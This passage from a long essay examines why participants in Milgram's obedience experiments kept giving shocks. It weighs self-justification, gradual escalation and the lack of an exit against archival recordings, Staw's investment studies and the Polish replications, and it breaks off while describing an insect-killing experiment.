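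The learner's spoken protests are a bigger problem for Gilbert, because most teachers went past all of these breakpoints. His account can explain this only if the protests stopped counting as reasons once the experimenter had calmly dismissed them. That may well have happened, as the experimenter told teachers they must go on whether the learner liked it or not. But if so, the experimenter's response to the protests kept people going more than the spacing of the switches did. The refusals fit Gilbert's account better, because most of those in the 1963 version came right after the learner pounded on the wall.

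Gilbert offered an argument and no new experiment. Researchers began to compare gradual with sudden escalation directly only in the 2000s.

### Versions that combine or amend the two

John Sabini and Maury Silver combined the two ideas in a 1980 essay on the Holocaust. They argued that because each shock is only slightly stronger than the last, a teacher who decides that the next one is wrong has no good defence of the one he has just given. The small steps therefore make it hard for him to draw a line, and drawing one at any point would mean condemning his own conduct.

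The argument resembles the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. The usual lesson is that a boundary can be real without being sharp. A teacher may be certain that 450 volts is wrong without knowing which shock was the first wrong one, and he can reasonably stop anywhere in the doubtful range. The argument therefore fails as logic, but it could still trap people, because a man with an experimenter waiting behind him has little time to think about vague boundaries.

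Lee Ross, a social psychologist at Stanford, agreed in 1988 that the small steps mattered, but put more weight on the lack of a way out. Many teachers said they didn't want to continue, but continued when the experimenter prodded them. Ross asked readers to imagine the same procedure with a button on the desk that the teacher could press to end the session, and expected far fewer people to go to 450 volts.

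Ross also complained that most explanations of Milgram's results fail what he called an empathy test, since they don't leave readers feeling that they might have done the same. The small-steps explanation does better on this test than the agentic state, because most people remember being drawn into something gradually. This helps explain why the idea is popular in textbooks, but it is not evidence that the idea is true.

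Milgram's own observations support Ross better. Many teachers decided they should not give another shock but failed to act on that decision. Milgram describes disobedience as gradual too, starting with private doubt and moving through complaints, open disagreement and threats to stop before the teacher stops. Each objection puts the teacher in a slightly stronger position to make the next. A graded series therefore also gives people time to work up to a refusal, which the usual accounts of small steps leave out. Milgram adds that objecting can have the opposite effect by letting the teacher feel he has taken a stand while he keeps pressing switches.

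### Where the explanations predict different behaviour

The explanations predict different results once an experimenter changes the procedure. None of these psychologists stated every prediction in the table, so several entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Change or observation | Self-justification (Milgram) | No breakpoint (Gilbert) | No way out (Ross) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else gives the first nineteen shocks and the teacher takes over at 300 volts | Many more refusals, because he has no shocks of his own to justify | Some more refusals, because he has not yet complied himself, though 300 still follows 285 | Little change |
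| The voltage jumps from 150 straight to 300 | Little change, because his earlier shocks still need justifying | More refusals at the jump | Little change |
| The teacher has a button that ends the session | Little change, because stopping would still condemn what he has done | Little change, because he still has no reason to stop now | Many more refusals |
| The session stops at 285 volts and resumes the next day | He still has the same shocks to justify | More refusals, because 285 volts is no longer fresh in his mind | More refusals, because he can simply stay at home |
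| What those who reach 450 volts think of the shocks | They have come to see them as more justified | Their opinion need not change | Many think them wrong throughout |

Sabini and Silver's version is the strictest because it requires both that the teacher gave the earlier shocks himself and that the next shock closely resembles them. Either a change of teacher or a large jump in shock level should therefore free him to stop.

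The last row is the easiest to check against Milgram's results, and the comparison doesn't favour self-justification. In a later condition, Milgram asked participants how strong a shock they would accept themselves. Of the 26 who had gone to the end, 19 were unwilling to receive the 450 volts they had just given, and three of them would accept no more than 45. This agrees with the high pain ratings in the 1963 version. Participants could still have believed that science justified severe shocks, which the question did not test.

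### Orders as an outside reason

Cognitive dissonance theory raises a difficulty for Milgram's argument. The experimenter's orders gave the teacher an outside reason for each shock, much as the $20 payment gave participants a reason to lie in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, so the teacher should have felt little need to justify what he had done.

According to The Psychologist, the experimenter told teachers who asked that he was responsible for any harm. Milgram describes a man who had reached 375 volts and was convinced that something had happened to the learner. The man asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility, and when the experimenter said he did, the man read quickly through the remaining words to 450 volts. Milgram noticed that such assurances visibly reduced the strain on teachers. They seem to have been relieved because they had handed the decision to someone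 else and no longer needed to believe that it was right.

Teachers had other ways to feel better without approving of what they did. Some pressed the switch for only about a tenth of the usual half-second, and later told Milgram that they had "asserted their humanity". Others stressed the correct answer when reading out the choices, hoping that the learner would take the hint and avoid the shock. Teachers who tried to make the shocks shorter or rarer presumably still thought there was something wrong with giving them.

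The best reply on Milgram's behalf is that the teachers were nominally free to leave. Nobody threatened them, and they could keep the $4.50 whatever they did. Milgram stressed that they had volunteered. He wrote that people who enter an arrangement freely feel committed to it, whereas those who obey a gunman stop when he leaves. Other dissonance research supports the idea that freedom matters. In 1967, Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones had students write essays against their own views. A small payment changed the students' opinions more than a large one, but only if they had felt free to refuse.

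This reply supports only part of the argument. Self-justification requires people to feel both that they acted freely and that they did harm. In Milgram's procedure, the feeling of freedom probably faded as the feeling of having done harm grew, because the experimenter used the prods mostly when the shocks were already strong. Participants could still have felt both in the middle of the series, especially the men who never argued enough to hear the stronger prods.

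Another of Milgram's conditions suggests that obedience depended mostly on outside pressure. After giving the first instructions, the experimenter left the room and gave the rest of his orders by telephone. Nine participants went to the end, compared with 26 when he sat a few feet away. If a teacher's own past acts had been enough to keep him going, he should have continued with nobody watching. Some of these teachers told the experimenter they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. They had no painful shocks to justify, so the condition doesn't rule out self-justification among those who did. But it shows that a graded series is much less effective when the person giving the orders is out of sight.

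### When teachers chose the level themselves

Milgram's "Carte blanche" condition presents a different difficulty. Each of the 40 teachers gave thirty shocks and could choose any switch each time. Milgram reports the highest level each teacher used.

| Highest shock the teacher chose | Number of teachers |
|---|---|
| 15 volts | 3 |
| 30 to 75 volts | 25 |
| 90 to 150 volts | 10 |
| 375 volts | 1 |
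| 450 volts | 1 |

The average level across all thirty shocks was switch 3.6, or about 54 volts. The learner first grunted at 75 volts, and 28 of the 40 teachers never went above that. Only two went past 150 volts, where the learner protested vehemently.

If self-justification pushes people up the scale, dissonance theory might seem to predict that the teachers who chose the shock level themselves would have gone furthest. They had no order to blame, so any painful shock they gave should have left them with more to justify than teachers under orders.

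Self-justification gives a teacher a reason to continue, but no reason to increase the voltage. If he wants to believe that 75 volts was acceptable, he can give 75 volts again. The standard rule required each shock to be stronger than the last, so he could avoid condemning the last shock only by giving a stronger one. The free-choice result shows that the escalation came from this rule, not from the teachers. It also makes it very unlikely that most of them enjoyed hurting people.

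The free-choice condition doesn't show that self-justification was absent when teachers had to raise the shock after each error. Most teachers who chose their own shock levels stopped increasing them before the learner showed real distress, so they had little to justify. To test whether past acts bind people, a researcher has to compare people who face the same bad situation and differ only in whether they caused it.

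### Staw's investment experiment

Barry Staw, then at Northwestern University, made that comparison with money in place of shocks. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), he asked 240 business students to play a company's financial manager. He was studying escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. The title alludes to a protest song about the Vietnam War, then the standard example of such escalation.

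Half of the students first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development. They then learned how the chosen division had done over the following years, and divided another $20 million between the two. The other half made only the second decision, after reading that a different manager had made the first. Within each half, some students read that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly.

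Students who had chosen a division themselves and seen it fail gave it about $13 million of the new money. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million. Failure alone made little difference, since students who inherited a failing division gave it about as much as others gave a successful one.

This is close to the first row of the table of predictions, with a new manager in place of a new teacher, and the result is what Milgram's argument requires. The money already spent and the financial reports can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both halves. A missing breakpoint can't explain it either, because there was only one earlier decision and the bad results gave everyone an obvious reason to change course.

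A weakness of the design is that students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, whereas many who inherited a choice would have preferred the other. The choosers may therefore have put in more money because they still believed in their division, rather than to defend themselves. But that belief should also have led them to favour it after good news, when the difference between choosers and inheritors was much smaller.

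Staw measured how much money the students gave and inferred that they wanted to justify themselves. Davis and Bobko (1986) hedge when they describe the standard reading of such experiments, writing that decision makers "ostensibly" feel responsible for the setback and seek to justify their earlier decision. Decision makers might instead read the evidence more favourably because they chose the project, and so honestly expect it to recover. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, tested whether people search for or evaluate information in a biased way after bad news about their own choice, and contradicted a widely cited 1987 study. Such a bias could be a form of self-justification or ordinary overconfidence.

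*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research, supports the basic effect. It found that people escalated more when they were responsible for the first decision, but also that other factors increased escalation, including the amount already spent. Responsibility is therefore a real cause, but the continued funding of a failing project is weak evidence that anyone is trying to justify an earlier decision.

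The dollar auction, which Allan Teger studied in a 1980 book, shows how people can get trapped for a different reason. Players bid for a dollar in small steps, and the second-highest bidder also has to pay his bid but gets nothing. If a player has bid 95 cents and his rival bids a dollar, he loses 95 cents by stopping but only 5 cents if he wins with $1.05. His rival then faces the same choice, and bids often rise well above a dollar. Each new bid increases the money a player loses by stopping, so he can get trapped without feeling guilty or lacking a breakpoint. Milgram's teachers didn't stand to lose money this way, so if stopping became harder for them, the reason was psychological.

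Bank lending provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, examined commercial loans and found that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation. The second finding fits Staw's result, since a new loan officer has no earlier judgement to defend. But a new officer may also have new information or stricter instructions, and a study of real loans can't easily separate their effects from that of responsibility. As a side effect of the policy, some lenders avoided the bank's intervention by resisting a downgrade of the borrower's risk rating, and then escalated their commitment to that borrower.

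Staw (1981) asked whether the familiar disasters show a real tendency to make bad decisions, or whether observers simply pick out, in hindsight, the cases in which persistence failed. Many successful projects looked hopeless halfway through, but nobody criticizes their managers for continuing to invest. Experiments avoid this problem by giving the groups they compare the same prospects. It remains in anecdotes about people whom small steps led into crime or atrocity, because these leave out everyone who took the first few steps and stopped.

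Staw's students are a poor match for Milgram's teachers on personal responsibility, the point that matters most to dissonance theory. The responsible students had chosen their division freely, and no authority offered to take the blame. At Yale, the experimenter gave the order and accepted the responsibility, so the teachers seem more like the students who inherited someone else's decision. Staw's result shows that people will go further to justify a choice they regard as their own. Whether it applies to the shock experiment depends on how many teachers still thought of the shocks as their choice by the time the learner was screaming.

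Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways to make people less likely to persist with a failing investment. One that worked was to set a minimum target in advance and agree to change course if the project missed it. This remedy would fit both Milgram's account and Gilbert's, because it lets decision makers stop without admitting that they were wrong to start, and it creates a breakpoint where there was none.

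## Where participants stopped and how they justified going on: Milgram's records re-examined, 1995 to 2026

In Milgram's experiments, the harm a teacher had already done increased along with the harm the experimenter asked for next, so nobody can separate their effects by listening to the tapes. Every man who reached 300 volts had already given the same nineteen shocks. Staw could make a cleaner comparison because he gave two groups of students the same failing division and varied only who had chosen it.

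Yale's archive holds recordings of the sessions, interviews conducted minutes afterwards and later questionnaires. Since the 1990s, researchers have used them to find out when participants began to object, what was happening when they stopped, and how they explained going on. If each shock made stopping harder, refusals should have become rarer as the series went on, and the men who reached the end should have come to view what they had done more favourably.

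### Early resistance and the final outcome

Andre Modigliani and François Rochat used recordings of one of Milgram's conditions to identify when each participant first clearly resisted. In *The Role of Interaction Sequences and the Timing of Resistance in Shaping Obedience and Defiance to Authority* (1995), they reported that the earlier a participant began to resist, the more likely he was to refuse in the end. Rochat and Blass examined the condition where the learner was a friend or relative in *Milgram's Unpublished Obedience Variation and its Historical Relevance* (2014). They similarly found that participants who questioned the experimenter early tended to be the ones who defied him. But only three of the 20 participants in that condition went to the end, which leaves very few obedient people to compare with the rest.

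Self-justification would produce this correlation. A teacher who first objects at 90 volts has five earlier shocks to defend, while one who first objects at 300 has nineteen. The early objector would also look inconsistent if he told the experimenter at 90 volts that he didn't like this and then went on without complaint at 200.

Differences between people would also produce this pattern. Some men care more about the learner than others do, or are less in awe of scientists. Such a man will object sooner and is more likely to refuse, even if the shocks he has already given don't influence him. Similarly, runners who are gasping after the first mile are less likely to finish a marathon, because poor fitness can cause both.

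Part of the correlation may also be an artifact of the comparison. A man who left at 150 volts must have shown his first resistance by then, while a man who stayed to 450 could have shown his at any of the thirty switches. Defiant participants would therefore show resistance earlier on average even if its timing had no effect. A fairer test would include only teachers who were still pressing switches at, say, 300 volts, and check whether those who had objected early were more likely to refuse later. Differences in character could still explain such a result, and to rule them out an experimenter would have to pick some teachers at random and get them to object early.

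Matthew Hollander, a sociologist, transcribed 117 sessions from five conditions and distinguished six ways of resisting, the most direct of which was to say something like "I can't do this anymore". According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he did the work, both obedient and defiant participants used all six, but the defiant ones started earlier and used a wider range. Of the defiant participants, 98 per cent explicitly tried to stop, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of the obedient ones.

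The 98 per cent figure means little, since it is hard to refuse without saying so. The more interesting figure is that more than four fifths of the men who went to 450 volts never told the experimenter outright that they wanted to stop. This is a problem for Ross's view that teachers continued because they could find no way out, since most of the obedient ones hardly tried to find one. They may have seen that trying would fail, or been too embarrassed to try. They may also have persuaded themselves that the shocks were all right, or never thought otherwise.

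### Refusals at 150 volts

Dominic Packer's *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008) examined where participants stopped rather than when they first objected. It combined the results of eight of Milgram's experiments in which the learner first asks to be let out at 150 volts. Participants in all eight were more likely to refuse at that point than at any other. Refusals were not associated with the learner's growing expressions of pain.

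The 1963 version serves as a rough control for this result. Its tenth switch had the same voltage and label, and teachers had already given the same nine shocks, but the learner was still silent and nobody stopped there. Refusals began only when he pounded on the wall (Milgram, 1963). The voltages rose evenly in both versions, but the learner reacted at different points, and this changed when participants refused.

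Packer suggests that the defiant participants thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders. His result also fits Gilbert's account, because a groan at 135 volts is only slightly worse than a complaint at 120, whereas a demand to be let out is a new kind of event.

The comparison between the two versions is hard to reconcile with self-justification. A teacher had given ten shocks when the learner first demanded release, and twenty when the learner first pounded on the wall in the 1963 version. If each shock makes it harder to stop, a breakpoint at 150 volts should lead many more people to refuse than one at 300. Yet the spoken protests made people refuse earlier without much changing the total, which was 15 of 40 men in the first version with spoken protests and 14 of 40 in the 1963 version.

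However, the two protests were not equally alarming. A man who pounds on the wall and then stops answering might be unconscious, which is arguably a better reason to stop than a shouted complaint. Participants may have been more trapped at 300 volts but also had a stronger reason to stop, and the two effects could have cancelled out. With 40 men in each version, the comparison could also miss a fairly large difference.

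Behaviour after 150 volts at first seems to fit self-justification better. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, calculated that 79 per cent of the participants who went past this point in one of Milgram's conditions continued to the end. Of the 40 participants in that condition, 26 reached 450 volts, so about 33 must have passed 150. About seven men therefore refused at 150 volts or before, and only about seven more refused at any of the next nineteen switches, although the learner screamed at many of them.

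Refusals became rarer as the reasons for refusing got stronger. But this would happen even if obeying earlier did not make participants more likely to obey later, because those most inclined to refuse leave first. Suppose 80 teachers hear three equally upsetting protests. Half have an even chance of refusing at each protest, and the other half never refuse. On average, 20 would refuse at the first protest, 10 at the second and 5 at the third.

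| Protest | Teachers still present | Refuse | Rate of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Second | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| Third | 50 | 5 | 10% |

The rate drops by more than half even though no teacher has changed. A researcher who saw only the last column might easily conclude that each shock made the next refusal harder.

Packer also found that experiments with more refusals at 150 volts had lower obedience overall, and that no other switch showed this relationship. Some of this is arithmetic, because a man who stops at 150 volts can't be among those who reach 450. The same is true of every other switch, but a switch where hardly anyone stops has little effect on the total. The correlation is good evidence that most of the deciding happened at 150 volts, but weaker evidence about what the men who decided to continue were thinking.

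Burger partly repeated the experiment with 70 adults in 2006. He ended the sessions at 150 volts for ethical reasons and used the pattern in Milgram's figures to estimate what the participants would have done afterwards. He found them only slightly less obedient than Milgram's participants. His estimate would work equally well whether passing 150 volts changes people or only shows who was already likely to continue, so it doesn't help in choosing between those explanations.

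### What participants said minutes afterwards

Milgram's staff interviewed participants straight after the sessions, and recorded the conversations. Hollander and Turowetz (2017), in *Normalizing trust*, analysed 91 of these interviews, 46 with obedient participants and 45 with defiant ones. They found four recurrent explanations for continuing:

- the participant was following instructions;
- he had made an agreement and was keeping it;
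- the experiment was important;
- the learner was not really being harmed.

Obedient participants used each of these justifications more often than defiant ones did. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the last was the most important, since most obedient participants gave it. Relatively few said they had gone on out of commitment to the experimenter or to science.

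None of the four explanations is the one Milgram's argument might lead us to expect, that participants had gone so far they could hardly stop. Some may have said something similar, but not often enough to form a category. The closest of the four is that they were keeping an agreement, but they made that agreement before the first shock.

This is weaker evidence against self-justification than it looks. Self-justification is supposed to work by changing what people believe about their acts, so a man who had justified himself successfully would not report doing so. He would say that the shocks had been acceptable, and "he wasn't really being harmed" is one of the most natural ways to say that. We should therefore expect to hear the most common explanation in the interviews both from people who had justified themselves successfully and from people who had sensibly trusted a Yale scientist not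 to let anybody get hurt.

Hollander and Turowetz lean towards something like the second reading. Writing for the educational publisher Hachette Learning, they argue that the teacher faced a confusing situation, with one man telling him to go on and another demanding that he stop. Obedient teachers responded by treating the situation as normal, which the two sociologists call "doing being ordinary". The experimenter's calm manner would have made this easier. On their account, a teacher would go on if he kept assuming that the experimenter's calm meant nothing was wrong, whether or not he felt guilty about earlier shocks.

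Small steps could still help the teacher keep assuming that the procedure was safe. If the experimenter had stayed calm at 285 volts and nothing terrible had happened, the teacher had some reason to expect the same at 300. Each uneventful shock would add a little more evidence of safety, which would lead people to continue even if they felt no need to justify the earlier shocks. Once the learner had fallen silent, though, the teacher could no longer tell whether the last shock had been uneventful.

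The interviews led to a separate dispute about engaged followership, the theory that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific purpose. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher had proposed it based partly on surveys in which former participants seemed "happy to have been of service". The Psychologist points out that people filled in those surveys long after Milgram had told them what the research was about, whereas the interviews recorded their immediate reactions. Haslam and Reicher replied in *A truth that does not always speak its name* (2018) that the interviews are compatible with their theory. The participants had said that they trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, and people tend to trust those they feel they are working with. That is fair, but people can also trust someone without sharing his goals.

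It is unclear how far to believe any of these answers. In *Just following orders?*, Gibson, Blenkinsopp and colleagues analysed the post-experiment interviews as conversations. They found that participants stressed their obedience when the interviewer pressed them to account for what they had done, and they criticise earlier work for treating such remarks as reports of an underlying process. A man who has just been asked by a researcher why he shocked a screaming stranger will look for an excuse, and "you told me to" is the obvious one to give a member of the research team. His claim that he thought the learner was unharmed may likewise have occurred to him only in the interview.

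### Doubts about whether the shocks were real

A participant who never believed the shocks were real had nothing to justify, and no psychological trap is needed to explain why he went to 450 volts. It therefore matters how many participants disbelieved. Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, compared participants' belief in the shocks with the shock levels they gave, but Milgram never published the comparison.

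In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2019), Gina Perry and three colleagues re-analysed 656 questionnaires completed by Milgram's participants. In 18 of 23 conditions, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. If belief made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in a hundred. Of the respondents, 56 per cent had defied the experimenter at some point. Perry told Dolan that participants who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

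Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reached nearly the opposite conclusion in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They say participants overwhelmingly affirmed that they believed in the experiment, and that obedient and defiant participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why so many men would have sweated and trembled over shocks they knew to be fake.

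The two sides mostly disagree about how sure a participant had to be to count as believing the shocks were real. In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram reports that 62.5 per cent of defiant participants and 47.9 per cent of obedient ones said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks. Adding those who had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real raises the figures to about 85 and 74 per cent. So most participants in both groups at least leaned towards believing, but the obedient ones were less sure. Disbelief can't explain most of the obedience, since nearly half of the obedient participants said they had no doubts, but it probably explains some of it.

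Even that depends on taking the participants' answers at face value, and they gave those answers after Milgram had revealed that the shocks were fake. By then, a man who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to remember doubting that the shocks were real. Someone who had refused to go on had a motive to remember believing in them, because defying the experimenter looks braver if he thought the learner was really suffering. These motives could produce the whole difference between the two groups' answers, even if nobody had any doubts during the session.

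The high pain ratings in the 1963 version suggest that this happened to some extent, since Milgram's question only makes sense if he asked it before revealing the deception. Perry and colleagues mention that teachers may have accepted the shocks as painful but not thought them harmful, which would reconcile the ratings with the interviews. The experimenter had told them much the same at the start.

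When participants began to doubt the shocks matters a great deal for the small-steps explanation. A man who saw through the set-up at 75 volts was never trapped. If he first doubted the shocks while filling in the questionnaire, his doubts had no influence on what he did. His disbelief would be the self-justification Milgram had in mind only if he talked himself into it somewhere around 200 or 300 volts, so that he could live with the shocks he had given and keep pressing. Milgram did not ask anyone at several points during a session whether they believed the shocks were real. Doing so would probably have made them suspicious and ruined the deception.

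### Rule-breaking on the tapes

Participants' actions during the sessions are better evidence than what they said afterwards, and the recordings show much more than the last switch each teacher pressed. In *From Legitimate to Illegitimate Violence* (Political Psychology, 2026), David Kaposi and David Sumeghy coded 136 recorded sessions from four conditions close to Milgram's standard version to check whether participants had also carried out the rest of the procedure.

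For every shock, the teacher had to read out the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. The experimenter took him through the sequence in the practice round and told him to follow it exactly, and the printed instructions stayed on the desk. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation when a teacher left out a step or carried it out in a way that defeated its purpose. The most common violation among obedient participants was to read the next question while the learner was still crying out, so the learner could not have heard it.

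The table gives their main results, as reported in Petrova's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) and Robbins's newsletter essay *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*.

| | Obedient participants | Defiant participants, before they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Shock sequences with at least one violation | 48.4% | 30.6% |
| Sequences with a protest in which the teacher talked over it | 28.7% | 9.4% |
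| Participants with no violations at all | None | 7 |

The first row probably exaggerates the difference between obedient and defiant participants. Violations were rare early in the series and common later, and the defiant participants had quit before many of the later shocks. But Robbins also reports that obedient participants talked over the learner more often than defiant ones at every point where he protested. That comparison takes people at the same stage of the series, so the two groups do seem to have behaved differently before the defiant participants quit.

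Both groups mostly kept to the rules while the learner was quiet and broke them much more often once his protests became intense, so violations did not grow evenly with the voltage. When he fell silent after 330 volts, the remaining participants did not return to the proper procedure, and more than 60 per cent of them were still breaking rules at every remaining step up to 450. The initial rise in violations, like the refusals, followed what the learner did. But its persistence fits a trap, because the men had mostly kept to the rules when the learner was quiet at the beginning and mostly broke them when he was quiet at the end.

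But the rule-breaking doesn't look much like self-justification. The memory study was the teachers' best justification, so a man who wanted to believe he was hurting someone for science had good reason to run it properly. Reading a question over the learner's screams made the test worthless and guaranteed another shock. It is odd that the men who gave the most shocks took so little care over the study that might have justified them, though people can be sloppy about work they believe in, especially under strain.

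One kind of violation fits dissonance theory better. Robbins notes that obedient participants left out the voltage announcement more often than defiant ones, and suggests that the obedient participants had "stopped telling themselves what they were doing". Not thinking about an act is a way to reduce discomfort without deciding that the act is right. It would therefore not create the pressure to continue that Milgram described, because the participant would have no favourable opinion of his earlier shocks to protect by giving another.

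Kaposi and Sumeghy put much of the blame on the experimenter, who prodded participants when they stopped giving shocks but rarely corrected them when they skipped other steps. They think participants took his silence to mean that the stated rules no longer applied and only the shocks mattered, and they compare this to coercive control, a term from domestic abuse research. If so, the sessions contained a second gradual escalation that Milgram had not designed. It would have been driven by the experimenter's tolerance rather than by guilt, with each uncorrected lapse making the next seem normal.

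They acknowledge that the tapes give no direct evidence of motive, and that the violations could have come from stress or forgetfulness. A simpler possibility is haste. A participant who badly wanted the session to end would talk through the screams, skip the announcement, and keep doing both after the screams stopped, whatever he believed about the shocks he had already given.

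## Experiments comparing gradual with sudden escalation, 2007 to 2020

Milgram never compared people who gave gradually stronger shocks with people who started with a strong one. Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb, his colleague at SWPS University in Poland, made that comparison in 2016.

Between 2007 and 2017, other psychologists compared gradual with sudden changes in other kinds of bad behaviour, such as cheating for money and bribing officials, or varied how many insects people killed before they were free to kill more. These tasks are not much like giving shocks in a laboratory, but some of the experiments keep the final choice the same and vary only what people did before it, which is hard to do with a rising series of shocks.

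### A strong shock without the climb

Gilbert had asked, rhetorically, what people would do if the experimenter told them to begin with a severe shock. Dolinski and Grzyb tested this with a first shock of 150 volts. If the small steps produce the obedience, people who start at 150 volts should refuse much more often than people who work up to it.

The experiment did not confirm this. A year later, Grzyb and Doliński (2017) wrote in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* that Gilbert's interpretation "has not been demonstrated empirically yet" and referred readers to their own test. Grzyb and Dolinski (2020) then tested the hypothesis in two studies in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience*, which apparently did not confirm it either.

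They still had some sympathy for the idea. The 2017 article says it helps explain how Germans came to commit Nazi crimes, starting by painting a Star of David on a shop window and moving on to throwing a stone through it. This anecdote leaves out everyone who painted the star and went no further, so it can't make up for the missing experimental support.

Dolinski and Grzyb prefer a different explanation for obedience in the laboratory. Medical Xpress (2024) describes it as a conflict between not wanting to hurt the learner and not wanting to disappoint the experimenter. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), a later article from the same university, cites a comparison of Milgram's conditions that fits this explanation. On average, 11 per cent of participants went to the end when they could stop without a direct clash with the experimenter, compared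 with 55 per cent when stopping meant a clash. The conditions also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fearing a clash.

A direct demand for a strong shock removes the learner's earlier protests as well as the smaller steps. In the gradual version, the learner grunts and then cries out, so a teacher who reaches the tenth switch has already ignored nine protests. A teacher who starts at that switch has no earlier shocks to justify, which should make it easier to refuse, but he also has no evidence that the shocks hurt, which gives him less reason to refuse. These two effects could cancel out, leaving no visible difference between the groups.

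A graded series also gives people ten chances to refuse, while a direct demand gives them one. In the 2017 experiment, which used the ordinary graded series, five people refused: one at the fourth switch, one at the seventh and three at the eighth. Nobody who pressed the eighth switch stopped after that. A comparison of total refusals would count all five against the graded series, even if the series made the people who stayed more willing to press the tenth switch.

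Applying Staw's investment design to shocks would solve both problems. Some participants would press the first nine switches themselves, while others would watch someone else press them, hear the learner's protests, and take over at the tenth. Both groups would then face the same demand with the same information, and would differ only in whether they had pressed the earlier switches themselves.

### What a null result at 150 volts excludes

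Dolinski and Grzyb, like Burger, stopped every session at the tenth switch to spare participants the worst of the strain. The participants in the 2017 experiment were 20 men and 20 women aged 21 to 57. Each signed a form saying they could leave at any time and keep the 50 złoty (about $12.50) they had received. The learner grunted at the first three shocks and cried out more and more loudly at the rest. Thirty-five of the 40 participants pressed all ten switches. With those 35, the experimenter had to say "Please continue" only four times in total and never needed a stronger prod.

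An earlier experiment with 80 people produced a similar rate. Smith (2017), in *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing*, reports that the researchers wanted to know whether the learner's sex made a difference, but had too few refusals to tell. Three times as many people refused when the learner was a woman, according to SPSP, but only eight people refused altogether, so the split was presumably six to two.

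Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. When almost everyone obeys, the experiment can hardly show that anything increases obedience, and any difference between groups depends on a handful of refusals.

The high rate is partly due to where the measurement stops. In Milgram's versions with spoken protests, the learner first demanded to be let out in response to the tenth shock, so the men who quit then had already pressed the tenth switch. The Polish procedure would count them as fully obedient. The 2025 experiment also removed the learner's final demand for release, so it left out both the clearest breakpoint in the series and the twenty switches after it.

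The size of the groups limits how small a difference a comparison can detect. Suppose that 90 per cent of people obey after a gradual increase in voltage. The middle column of the table shows how low the obedience rate would have to be among people who start at 150 volts for a standard significance test to detect the difference four times out of five. The last column assumes that exactly 90 per cent of each group obeys, and gives the largest true difference compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence. All figures are approximate.

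| People in each group | Rate the second group must fall to | True difference still possible after identical results |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51% | 21 percentage points |
| 40 | 64% | 14 points |
| 100 | 75% | 9 points |
| 200 | 80% | 6 points |

The groups in this line of research have mostly had 20 or 40 people. At that size, a null result rules out the claim that hardly anyone would give 150 volts without working up to it, but it does not rule out the possibility that the small steps halve refusals from 20 per cent to 10. Researchers would need about 400 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, and each person needs a separate session with an actor and a long debriefing.

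In the 2025 experiment, half of the 80 participants first taught the learner the syllables, while the others only tested him. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to go on, compared with 4 of the 40 who had not. If teaching had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time. If the true rates were those observed, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the difference about two times in three.

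That experiment also used a finer measure, the number of prods the experimenter needed to give. People who had taught the learner needed significantly more prods. Counting prods could also test the effect of small steps. If each shock makes the next one easier to give, people who work up to 150 volts should need fewer prods at the tenth switch than people who start there, even if nearly everyone in both groups eventually presses it.

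Most other comparisons using the ten-switch procedure have also found no significant difference. People who expected to change places with the learner obeyed about as often as people who did not (18 of 20 against 17 of 20). Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, found no significant effect of moving the experiment out of the university or of presenting it as marketing research. These factors may not matter, but when a procedure yields so many null results, one more is weak evidence against any particular explanation. The procedure can still detect large effects, since Medical Xpress reports that people obeyed more when the authority was physically close.

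Running the series to 450 volts might reveal a much larger effect than stopping at 150. Milgram's students expected about one person in a hundred to press the last switch, and a direct demand for 450 volts might produce a rate not far above that. A direct demand for 150 volts is probably not alarming enough that people would have to be led up to it gradually. The longer series would not make the statistics more sensitive, though. If 65 per cent went to the end after a gradual increase, groups of 40 would detect a fall only if the rate dropped to about 34 per cent or lower.

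The early stop is an even bigger limitation for testing self-justification. People justify acts that trouble them, and participants who press ten switches with almost no spoken hesitation don't seem very troubled. The 2016 and 2020 results therefore count mainly against the idea that gradual escalation is enough by itself to raise obedience. They provide much less evidence about how guilt affects someone who has reached 300 volts.

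### Killing insects in a coffee grinder

In 2007, Andy Martens and colleagues described an experiment that varied guilt without hurting anybody. People fed live bugs into a tube on top of a modified coffee grinder, which appeared to grind them up. According to Improbable Research's *Dr. Martens' Extermination Machine* (2012), a hidden stopper kept the bugs away from the blades. Pressing the button spun the blades, and scraps of paper inside imitated the sound of a bug being ground.

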